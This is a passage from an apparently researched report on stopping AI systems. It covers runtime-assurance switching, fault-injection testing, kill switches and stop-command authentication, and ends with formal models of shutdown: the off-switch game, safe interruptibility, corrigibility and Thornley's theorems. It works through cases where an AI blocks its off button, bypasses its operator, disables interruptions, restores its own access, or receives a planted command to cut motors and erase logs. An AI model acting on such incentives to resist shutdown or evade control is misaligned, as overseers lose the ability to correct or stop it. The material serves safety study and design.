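The rule looks two intervals ahead because the monitor will not check again for a whole interval, and the backup then needs time to act. A longer interval moves the switching boundary further from the obstacles, so the backup takes over more often when there is no need.

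The traditional design lacked step 4. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note that the backup traditionally stayed in control forever after a switch, and they add a way to return control and to retrain the neural network on its mistakes. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) drop the traditional requirement that engineers prove the backup safe in advance. Their system checks the backup's proposed commands while it runs, so even the backup can be a neural network.

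### A time budget for the water plant

A stop works in time if detection, decision, command and actuation together take less time than the process needs to become dangerous. In the water plant's chlorine overdose, water spends an average of six hours in the tank, but because water mixes in real tanks, the first overdosed water might reach the outlet after two hours. All four steps must then fit within those two hours, and the calculation should use the worst-case time for each.

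The table compares three ways of detecting and stopping the overdose. In the first, the operator draws a sample every four hours and needs 20 minutes to test it. In the other two, a second analyser takes a reading every five minutes and raises the alarm after three high readings in a row. The third also has a relay that automatically disconnects the AI and closes the tank's outlet.

| Step | Hand-drawn samples | Analyser and operator | Analyser and relay |
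|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 260 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Decision | 30 min | 30 min | none |
| Command | 1 min | 1 min | under 1 min |
| Closing the outlet | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| Total | 301 min | 56 min | about 25 min |

Hand-drawn samples miss the two-hour limit by three hours, though they would meet a six-hour limit. The plant should therefore measure how fast water crosses the tank, for instance by adding a harmless tracer, before buying a better switch.

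There is far less time to stop a dangerous rise in pressure than one in chlorine. Suppose the AI speeds up the pumps against a half-closed valve. The pressure climbs from its normal 6 bar by 0.1 bar a second, and the pipe may burst at 10. A monitor reads the gauge every 2 seconds, the relay takes 1 second, and the pressure keeps rising for 12 seconds after the pumps begin to slow. In those 15 seconds the pressure rises by 1.5 bar, so the monitor has to trip at 8.5 bar or lower.

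If an operator needs another 30 seconds to react to an alarm, the pressure rises by 4.5 bar before it peaks. The alarm would have to sound at 5.5 bar, which is below the normal pressure. On these figures, the operator's button cannot protect the pipe, however well it works, so the plant needs an automatic stop.

### What test campaigns have found

Desai and colleagues stress-tested their design on a simulated surveillance drone, which flew between random points for 104 hours and covered about 1,505 kilometres. The backup took control and averted a possible failure 109 times. The drone still crashed 34 times, each time because the computer did not run the backup program soon enough after the monitor triggered the switch. If these crashes are not counted among the 109 takeovers, the switch failed about 24 per cent of the times it was needed.

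The team's mathematical proof that the design was safe assumed that each program would run on time. Desai and colleagues expected that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when programs run, would prevent such crashes, but they left that for later work. Run-time assurance also slowed the drone. It took 14 seconds to fly a short course with run-time assurance, compared with 10 seconds under the complex controller alone, when it could collide with obstacles, and 24 seconds under the backup alone.

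A more recent test campaign shows how much the test conditions matter. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built a Simplex system for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. They first ran 4,000 simulations, reversing the main controller's steering for three seconds in each, and the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres from the path. Taken at face value, 4,000 runs without a failure support a failure probability below about 0.00075 with 95 per cent confidence, which is in the range of SIL 3.

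These simulations used the same equations of motion that the team had used to derive the switching rule. On the physical robot, the same look-ahead of 0.05 seconds failed in more than half of the takeovers. The team repeated the test with longer look-aheads, injecting faults at random while the robot drove in circles. Adding up the results for all controllers and circles gives these totals:

| Look-ahead | Takeovers by the backup | Times the robot broke the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation |
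|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The equations had left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Results from a more detailed simulator, which included wheel slip and sensor noise, had shown that short look-aheads would fail and suggested that 0.5 seconds would be enough, which was nearly right. The 70 takeovers without a violation at 0.75 seconds support a failure probability below about 4 per cent. This claim is much weaker than the one from the first simulations, but more believable.

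In these tests, an ordinary controller with reversed steering simulated a faulty AI. The team then let a neural network, trained to imitate a human driver, steer the robot around an urban track three times. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the backup took over three times in all, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. Three runs are too few to estimate reliably how often such a system would fail.

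Jäger and colleagues also report a needless switch to the backup, lasting one control cycle. It happened because the navigation software replanned the route and the new path's curvature jumped. Similar jumps triggered the backup at the start and end of the urban runs, but the team did not count those switches. An operator probably would have, since they would look to her like any other stop.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) measures the effect of needless stops more directly, in 60 runs of a driving simulator. The researchers made a learned driver miss an obstacle by replaying the commands it had given on an empty road. With the obstacle in its lane, the car crashed in all 10 runs without a safety layer and in none of the 20 runs with one. When the obstacle was in the next lane, where it was harmless, the car completed all 10 routes without a safety layer. It finished only one of 10 with a plain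 safety layer, which braked for the obstacle, and seven of 10 with a version that took lane markings into account.

The lane-aware version gets its lane markings from the same learned system it is supposed to guard. *Synergistic Simplex* permits this only where the function supplying the data doesn't affect the one being guarded. Lane detection and obstacle detection are separate tasks, so a fault in one need not cause a fault in the other. The paper proves that using output from an earlier stage that feeds the obstacle detector would void the guarantee, because one fault could then make both the detector and its guard fail. All the runs assumed working sensors, stationary obstacles and correct lane markings.

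Some safety layers act too often to be considered a last resort. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone completed one type of mission 7 times in 36 without its safety shield and 19 or 20 times with it. Across 180 missions of all types, the shield intervened an average of nearly seven times per mission. The success rate therefore measures the controller and shield together, and is of little use for predicting how well either would work if the other were replaced.

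Caution has another drawback when the AI is still learning. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026), a monitor judged a long run of a drone's actions unsafe in the narrow part of a canyon and even just after the drone had left it. The paper notes that a learning controller gathers more data to improve from when there are fewer takeovers.

### Injecting faults

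Waiting for an AI to fail by itself would take too long, so testers cause failures on purpose, a method called fault injection. Jäger and colleagues reversed the steering, *Synergistic Simplex* replayed old commands, and Desai and colleagues put bugs into route-planning software. These tests measure how well the stop responds to a fault, but they can't show how often the fault will occur in service.

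At the water plant, a tester could make the AI's chlorine sensor read 6 milligrams too low, freeze the second analyser at a normal value, hang the AI's computer or unplug the network. Each fault tests a different step. For example, the low reading tests detection, and the unplugged network tests whether the stop command still arrives. The tester should then combine faults, because the stop must also work when an overdose happens while the network is down.

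Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real equipment to a simulated process, so testers can check a stop function without overdosing a town's water. The tester wires the plant's relay, logic unit and operator's switch to a computer that simulates the river, pumps and tank. When the simulated AI overdoses the water, the real relay has to open, and the tester can time it. Desai and colleagues used a related method, running the drone's real autopilot firmware against a simulated aircraft. The 34 crashes in their tests came from how the computer scheduled its programs, a kind of fault that a purely mathematical simulation with perfect timing would have missed.

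Such timing tests should look for the slowest response. In 81,749 cycles on Jäger and colleagues' robot, the monitor's calculation took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. Even the slowest calculation fit easily into the robot's 50-millisecond control cycle, but the team said the gap between the average and the worst case needs a formal analysis, since a test may not produce the slowest possible calculation.

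Faults can also enter above the level that the monitor watches. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) injected faulty high-level commands into a simulated driving system and found that safety checks on the vehicle's movements were not enough to ensure that it carried out its mission correctly. The water plant's AI could similarly underestimate the town's morning demand and slowly empty the tank while keeping every dose and pressure within limits, so a monitor that checks only doses and pressures would not trip.

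The monitor can be off or broken when it is needed. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) examines the hazards of a neural-network autopilot with a safety pilot who can take control at any time and can also switch the monitor off. The monitor sends a fault signal if a fault stops it from protecting the aircraft. Tests should include flights with the monitor off or broken, to find out whether the pilot realises that nothing else is protecting the aircraft.

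### Controllability tests in ISO/IEC TS 8200

Clause 9 of ISO/IEC TS 8200, a specification on controllability, divides the work into verification and validation. In ordinary engineering usage, verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the need it was built for. The clause places functional and non-functional tests under verification, and annexes give examples of how to document the results.

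Functional tests check whether a control does what it should. ISO/IEC consider control effective if it works as intended, goes through the correct set of control points and has acceptable side effects. At the water plant, a tester would type in a new chlorine dose and check that the AI still runs the pumps, then turn the stop switch and check that the AI has lost all three functions. She would repeat the stop test from every state on the designers' list, including start-up, a low tank and a software update.

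Non-functional tests measure how well the control works, such as how quickly it acts and whether a busy network slows it down. The specification says that a transfer of control should ideally stay within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, with minimal interruption to both the AI system and whoever takes over. As a pass mark, the plant could require the relay to open within a second even when every alarm is sounding.

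The designers have to make such tests possible. ISO/IEC recommend that each state last long enough to test, that qualified people can observe it, and that a defined set of operations can produce it. For example, if the plant's AI enters flood mode only when the river is high, nobody can test a stop from flood mode when the river is low unless the designers have provided a way to switch that mode on.

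The clause also covers retrospective validation, which usually means validating a system already in service from its records. A plant that has logged its stop times for three years can check whether they stayed within the time budget, which is much cheaper than running a new test campaign.

### Stopping AI in a data centre

The water plant's operator can cut one wire between the AI and the pumps, even if the AI runs in a vendor's data centre. A software agent is harder to stop because it acts through accounts, web services and programs on many machines. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 analysis by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji for the Georgetown University research centre CSET, sets out the options for policymakers. It describes switches at several levels, from the chips and buildings that run an AI system to the software and networks through which it acts.

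Each level offers narrow and broad actions. A network operator can block a single internet address or cut the connections between many. A data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds options for data centres, such as limits on the links between chips. Broader actions are more likely to stop everything that needs to be stopped, but they do more collateral damage. If the vendor cut power to its data centre to stop the water plant's AI, it might also stop the AI at 40 other plants, which would all need their fallbacks in the same minute.

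The right action depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that blocking an address or restricting access may be enough against a criminal who misuses a commercial model. An agent that has escaped from its test environment without its developer noticing may require several broad actions at once and much more coordination.

Each level also has an owner, who has the technical means to carry out the stop and may not be the AI's developer. Before anyone gives the order, they need to know where the incident comes from, which action would end it with the least disruption, who can carry it out and how to reach them. If it takes 20 minutes to trace an agent, 40 to reach the duty engineer at the right data centre and 10 to act, an agent that sends one fraudulent email a second will have sent 4,200 by then. A useful test would be to ring the engineer at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and time how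 long they take to answer.

Feldgoise and colleagues also ask how to verify that the intervention worked. Silence from the agent is weak evidence, since it may have started other programs or scheduled a task for the next day. Better evidence comes from outside the agent. The cloud provider's list of running jobs should be empty, the agent's passwords should no longer work, and traffic from its addresses should have stopped. A tester can check the method with a harmless agent that starts a second program on another machine before the stop. The stop procedure fails this test if it reports success while the second program is still running.

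### Why the stop must sit outside the model

Telling a model to stop works only if the model receives the instruction, interprets it correctly and follows it. Its ability to do these things is in doubt when someone wants to stop it. An external stop removes the AI's means of acting, so it does not depend on the model's compliance. Ancel et al. (2024) describe NASA drone flight tests in which the run-time assurance software likewise ran independently of the autopilot, and either the software or the pilot could start the emergency response.

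*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) tested a geofence, a boundary the aircraft may not cross, on drones flown by language models. A server outside the model enforces the boundary. During a real flight, a script commanded the drone to fly to a target 30 metres beyond the fence. The server rejected the command, and the drone held its position and then landed normally. The researchers also tried a radio kill switch on both of their GPS-guided aircraft. These trials show that the mechanisms can work, but there were too few to estimate a failure rate.

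An external switch protects people only as long as the AI cannot reach it. A software agent with an administrator's password may be able to restore its own access or delete records of its actions. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), AI companies are building emergency shutdown mechanisms, but researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Testers can reduce that uncertainty by giving a capable model the same access as the deployed agent, asking it to defeat the stop function, and fixing any weaknesses it finds.

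### Authenticating stop commands

A forged stop command can be as dangerous as a missed one, because a drone that cuts its motors in mid-air will fall. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* includes a test mission that feeds the model a planted instruction to cut the motors and erase the logs. The model passes if neither happens. In a single trial on a real aircraft, the model refused the instruction and the drone never armed its motors.

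An attacker who can send stop commands to the water plant can force it onto its backup during a flood, when the backup performs worst. The remote stop should therefore require a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. It should also require a number that changes with each command, so that an attacker can't reuse a recorded one.

Authentication can also lock out authorized operators. An operator who has forgotten her password must still be able to stop the AI, so the stop switch in the control room should not require one. The room's locked door already keeps strangers away from the switch. Restarting the AI can require stricter checks, because a delayed restart rarely hurts anyone if the fallback is sound.

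Testers should send forged, altered and replayed commands to the remote stop, which should reject them all. They should then send genuine commands while the clock is wrong, the certificate has expired or the server that checks the keys is down. Two otherwise independent stop channels that use the same key server have a common cause of failure, and no test of the relays would reveal it.

In another design, the control room sends a signed permission to run every minute, and the relay disconnects the AI if five minutes pass without one. A stop therefore doesn't depend on a message getting through, and an attacker who jams the network causes a stop instead of preventing it. But every long network fault also causes a stop, and the five-minute wait counts against the time budget.

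### Drills without the AI

Even when the stop function works perfectly, the plant then depends on its fallback. The plant can test the fallback by switching the AI off for a day, with a senior engineer ready to step in. The drill should measure how long chlorine and pressure take to settle within limits, how often they leave those limits afterwards, and whether the operator can find workable settings by hand. Every operator should take a turn, because the most experienced operator's results are a poor guide to how the others would perform.

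The season of a drill also matters, because the plant's backup doesn't adjust for how dirty the river is. It may pass every drill in August and fail in the spring floods. Suppose a flood drill shows that operators need 90 minutes to find the right coagulant dose by hand, but the filters start letting dirt through after 60. The plant then has no working fallback for floods, even though its switch has passed every test.

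In hospitals the fallback is usually a clinician. The American Medical Association reported a speech in which Dr Ehrenfeld imagined an operating room where an algorithm controls a patient's ventilator, and said he would need to know how to hit the off switch. The patient still has to breathe, so the switch must leave the ventilator running on settings that a doctor has chosen. Someone in the room must still know how to choose those settings. Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals are adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment as they introduce AI.

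*The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that hospital IT leaders, including Dr Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health in Indiana, now have the kill switch designed before an AI tool launches. *Health systems can’t easily ‘turn off’ gen AI after production*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives one reason to do this early. Umberto Tachinardi, chief digital officer of UC Health in Cincinnati, observed that people who dislike an AI tool in their private lives can stop using it. A hospital has a harder time once its staff and other software depend on the tool.

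*How do hospitals define 'safe to deploy' for AI?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Parkview also sorts its tools by risk. Tools that influence diagnosis or treatment go through rigorous rounds of validation, while a scheduling assistant gets a lighter review. A sensible launch test for the higher-risk tools would be to switch one off on a single ward and check that its old risk scores disappear from the screens. If yesterday's score still looked current, that would be the same kind of failure as the backup controller that keeps dosing at the AI's last setting.

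Detecting harm may be the slowest step in stopping an AI tool in a hospital. Being able to switch off a tool in ten seconds helps little if the hospital takes three months to learn that it should. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute at Duke University, found that existing patient safety systems have difficulty catching harm from AI. Patients and their families are often the first to notice a problem, but they usually can't tell that an AI tool was involved.

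### Limits of testing

Testers can cover only a small part of the situations a system may face. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent, such as a flood, a blocked filter or a new operator, produce about a million combinations. Testing them all at one a minute would take about two years. Testers therefore choose the combinations that seem most dangerous, and a stop can still fail in a combination that nobody thought of.

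Test results also go out of date when the AI changes. Desai and colleagues' switching rule covers any command the complex controller might give, so retraining the controller does not invalidate the rule, though it can raise the demand rate. If a vendor updates the water plant's AI every month and a full set of tests takes six weeks, the plant will never run a version it has finished testing. The plant could refuse most updates, or agree with the vendor on a shorter set of tests that every update must pass before installation.

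People are the hardest part of the system to test fairly. An operator who knows that a drill is coming will watch the screens more closely, so the drill measures how fast she acts once she is alert, but not whether she would have noticed a problem during an ordinary shift. Surprise drills are better, but an extra engineer in the control room can alert the operator to them. Spurious stops can provide some of the missing evidence, because they are unplanned, sometimes happen at night, and show how the operator on duty copes when the AI suddenly shuts down. The plant can record her response time without causing any further interruption.

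## Mathematical models of a machine that accepts being switched off

A switch that an AI system cannot reach works whatever goal the designers gave the AI. If the AI can affect the switch or the person who controls it, the goal matters, because being switched off can keep the AI from achieving it. The researcher Stuart Russell's much-quoted summary is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose the controller at the invented water plant earns a score for every litre of clean water it delivers. It delivers nothing while it is off, so a plan that keeps it running scores higher than one that lets the operator stop it, even if the AI has no survival instinct.

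Since about 2015, researchers have looked for goals and learning rules that would give a machine no reason to interfere with its off switch. Their models describe machines as having beliefs and preferences. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, notes that this can be shorthand for saying that a machine acts as if it had them. A machine "prefers" one option to another if it ranks the first higher and reliably picks it.

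### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the best-known model. A robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure whether the action would help or harm her.

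Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. The robot's choices have these average values:

- acting at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1;
- switching off: 0;
- waiting for a human who always judges correctly: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

Waiting is the robot's best choice because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other choices, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or do harm.

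Real operators make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e, or 7 − 13e. This is more than 1 as long as e is below 6/13, or about 0.46, so an uncertain robot should defer even to a fairly poor judge.

A more confident robot should not wait. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so waiting is better only if e is below about 0.02.

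| | Unsure robot (0.7 and 0.3) | Confident robot (0.99 and 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 1 | 9.7 |
| Waits for a perfect judge | 7 | 9.9 |
| Waits for someone who errs one time in ten | 5.7 | 8.9 |
| Error rate at which acting becomes better | 46% | 2% |

If the operator errs one time in ten, the robot stops deferring once it is about 95 per cent sure that the action is good.

The kind of error the operator makes also matters. If she has such severe automation bias that she approves everything, waiting is worth 7 − 6 = 1 to the unsure robot, the same as acting alone. The game also has no penalty for waiting. Even a perfect judge adds only 0.2 to the confident robot's payoff, so a delay that lowers the payoff by more than that is a reason not to ask.

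Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which people err less when more is at stake. The human allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means she judges less accurately. If β is 10, she allows the good action 73 per cent of the time and the bad one 12 per cent. Waiting is then worth 4.4 to the unsure robot, which defers, and 7.2 to the confident one, which does not.

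They also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here E[π′] measures how strongly the human's approval depends on the action's actual value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait for her when it is uncertain and her judgement is good, and less when its best guess is strongly for or against the action.

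### What the game implies for human control

In this model, the robot defers to the human only as long as her judgement improves the result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The case for deference weakens as the machine becomes more certain or the human less reliable, and better AI models will tend to be more certain.

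The game therefore supports only one of the two grounds for human control in the OECD's principles. Under stated conditions, it provides a safety argument for an off-switch, but it assigns no value to the idea that people are entitled to a say in decisions about their own lives even when a machine would decide better. Anyone who holds that view needs a machine that lets people stop it even when it calculates that stopping is a mistake.

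In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, a robot that is less sure than the evidence warrants is more willing to wait but produces less value, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making every robot extremely unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an agent will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

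### A machine that is wrongly sure

The most serious objection to the game is that the robot's confidence may be mistaken. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.99 to the action being good, but the true probability is 0.7, and the operator errs one time in ten. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 8.9, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth 1 and waiting 5.7. People want an off-switch mainly for machines that are confidently wrong, but a machine that follows this calculation will ignore the switch when it is confidently wrong.

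If the robot assigns zero probability to a bad outcome, nothing the human does can raise that probability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a completely certain robot has reason to wait for the human's decision only if the human never errs.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, object that a machine can also be unsure about the wrong thing. They imagine a machine with the goal of maximising people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The machine would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because it has no doubts about its goal.

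*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reworks the game so that the robot learns the human's values from her choices. The paper proves that when the human makes mistakes, the robot will stay under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her values. A standard neural network that outputs a single best estimate does not represent this uncertainty.

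They also find a problem in how developers collect preferences. Developers often show a person two answers from a language model and make her pick one, even if she can't compare them. She may then pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. The robot takes this inconsistency as a sign of poor judgement, which in the game gives it less reason to defer to her. Letting people answer "I can't compare these" would remove this misleading evidence.

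### Private information

The original game assumes that the human knows at least as much about the action as the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an assistant offers to run a program that deletes files on a user's computer. Only the user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the program is legacy or modern code. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

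| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 faces an average payoff of −1 and refuses, while a user with version 2.0 faces an average of +2 and agrees. The average over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore bypasses the user half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and their goals are identical.

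If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would approve only the two good combinations, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. They also construct cases in which giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange a limited message, makes it optimal for the machine to defer less often. A plant's designers therefore can't assume that adding a gauge to the operator's screen will give the AI more reason to consult her.

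The proofs for these models assume that the machine makes a single decision, the human is rational, consulting her has no drawbacks, and the two share a goal. When they do share a goal, the machine's decisions to bypass her benefit her on average. But she can't tell from the outside whether a machine bypassed her for her benefit or because its goal was wrong.

### Learning from interruptions

Many AI systems learn by trial and error from rewards, a method called reinforcement learning, and stopping such a system can change what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, someone shuts it down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for the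 outdoor job to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody meant to teach it that. Another robot might learn to disable the button that shuts it down.

A learning agent is safely interruptible if it ends up behaving as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. It then has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong partly achieve this by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in the outside world. For example, a robot that is made to go indoors goes as if it had chosen to. Whether it still learns to avoid or seek interruptions depends on how it updates its estimates.

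After each step, a learning algorithm revises its estimate of how good that step was, using the reward r and the value of what comes next, multiplied by a discount γ for delay. Two standard algorithms differ in the last term:

- Q-learning uses r + γ × (value of the best next action);
- Sarsa uses r + γ × (value of the next action actually taken).

Suppose the robot has gone outside and someone forces it back in. Q-learning still credits the trip with the value of carrying a box, because that was the best action available. Ignoring the discount, going outside is worth 1, so the robot keeps doing it. Sarsa credits the trip with what happened, which is 1 on dry days and 0 on wet ones. The average is 0.5, which is less than the value of sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside. Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible without modification. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible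 too. Its update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the human forced on it.

Policy-gradient methods adjust a system's behaviour directly, and developers often use them to train language models. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments for learning agents, lists these methods as not safely interruptible, like Sarsa, though a simple modification sometimes helps. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all such methods can be fixed easily.

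The proofs depend on strong assumptions, including that the reward is correct from the start. For Q-learning and Sarsa, the robot must also be able to get from any situation to any other, and it must keep trying every action. A water plant can't allow that, because some mistakes there can't be undone.

The robot must also sometimes ignore the button while it learns, or it might never explore the situations in which people always stop it. The chance that a press works has to rise towards 1 over time. For one idealised agent, Orseau and Armstrong use a chance of 1 − 1/log(t + 1) after t steps. After a million steps, or nearly two years at one decision a minute, about one press in 14 would still do nothing, which is a probability of failure on demand of 0.07. Designers can choose a faster schedule for Q-learning, but the robot would then explore more slowly. A plant could also keep a separate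 switch that always works.

An agent that behaves as though nobody will interrupt it does not prepare for a stop. Orseau and Armstrong point out that this is a drawback for planned stops, such as an hour of maintenance every night at 2 a.m., because the machine ought to finish or hand over its work first. They suggest that planned stops may need a completely different solution.

Safe interruption is harder when several machines learn side by side, because each can learn from interruptions of the others. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2017) gives conditions that are enough for safe interruptibility when the machines learn about their joint actions, but not when each learns independently. Independent learners can still be safely interruptible if they can detect interruptions and discard the affected observations.

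### Corrigibility

Accepting a stop is only part of what an operator would want from a machine that could resist one. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it meets four conditions:

- it tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- it does not manipulate or deceive its programmers;
- it tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports them;
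- it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including when it builds other agents.

The last condition matters for software that can start other software. *Human Control* (2023), a formal treatment of the same problem, counts an AI system as shut down only if every agent it has created has also shut down.

An obvious approach is to reward the machine for shutting down when someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that too small a reward makes it try to prevent the press and too large a reward makes it try to cause one. The water plant shows how narrow the gap can be. Suppose that running normally is worth 10 to the AI, that the operator will press the button with probability 0.2, and that the reward for shutting down is r. The AI has three options:

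- leave the button alone: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2r = 8 + 0.2r;
- block the button, at a cost of 1: 9;
- make sure that someone presses it: r.

The AI blocks the button if r is below 5 and gets itself shut down if r is above 10. Between these values it leaves the button alone. If the penalty for blocking is only 0.1, the acceptable range shrinks to between 9.5 and 10, and if there is no penalty, only exactly 10 works.

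Utility indifference sets the AI's reward for shutting down equal to what it could earn by running. This removes its incentive to cause or prevent shutdown, but the reward must be updated whenever the value of running changes. If a flood raises that value to 14 and the reward stays at 10, leaving the button alone is worth 13.2, while blocking it by an easy method is worth 13.9. An indifferent AI also has no reason to fix or report a broken button, so it does not meet the full definition of corrigibility.

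Soares and colleagues also don't think that penalties for deception or for blocking the button would work. A machine that gains from misleading its programmers would look for ways to do so that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil, which nobody would do. They want a machine that never has an incentive to resist, but in 2015 they had no design that met all their requirements.

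### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley asks whether this failure was bad luck or a sign of a deeper problem. He defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about agents powerful enough to interfere with the button.

According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers the outcome where the button stays unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers the outcome where someone presses it will try to cause the press. The proof needs six conditions, most of which are ordinary requirements of consistency, such as transitivity (an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), planning at least one step ahead, and preferring a better chance of a better outcome. The most doubtful condition is that the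 agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thornley doubts that training an aversion to tampering would give real assurance, because engineers can't yet confirm that such an aversion is general and strong enough.

The second theorem shows that a useful agent will usually have such a preference. For example, an agent that looks for facts might find anywhere from 0 to 5 of them, in either a short run or a long one, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. If its preferences are also transitive, and complete in the sense that it can rank any two options or call them equal, it can be neutral about at most 6 of the pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to want the button pressed or unpressed.

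The third theorem is that a patient agent will make sacrifices for this. Suppose an agent would rather find 4 facts today and 7 tomorrow than 5 on each day, and would rather find 5 on each day than find 5 today and then shut down. By transitivity, it prefers 4 today and 7 tomorrow to 5 today and a shutdown, so it will give up a fact today to avoid being off tomorrow. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up, and an agent with no patience is of little use.

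Thornley uses the theorems to look for solutions, since any agent that leaves its button alone must violate at least one of their conditions. He proposes dropping the completeness condition, so that the agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. It would then try to do well in whatever time it gets without trying to get more. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes experiments in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way to collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents learned to choose almost evenly between short and long runs and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in each.

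Thorstad objects that agents are less useful if they choose at random between short and long runs. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 100, such an agent averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent always takes the long run and gets 100. The loss has no upper limit, because the long run's payoff can always be larger.

### Does a request to stop change the machine's mind?

Thorstad also argues that Thornley's first theorem leaves out the most relevant event, a human asking the machine to stop. The request is evidence that something is wrong, and a machine that cares about what people want should take it into account. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers to eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

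Whether this argument works can depend on how harmful a bad action would be. Suppose a machine assigns a 99 per cent probability to its action being good, and an operator who is wrong one time in ten tells it to stop. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action is bad rises from 1 per cent to 0.009/(0.009 + 0.099), or about 8 per cent. If a good action is worth 10 and a bad one −20, continuing still has an expected value of 7.5, so the machine has no reason to obey. If a bad action is worth −500 instead, the request lowers the expected value of continuing from 4.9 to about −32, so the machine stops.

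Thorstad's argument is about existential catastrophe. It is strong there because the losses are enormous, as long as the machine cares about the loss and believes that the operator has some judgement. It is weaker for a water plant, where most stops concern moderate harms and a confident machine could reasonably conclude that the operator is probably wrong.

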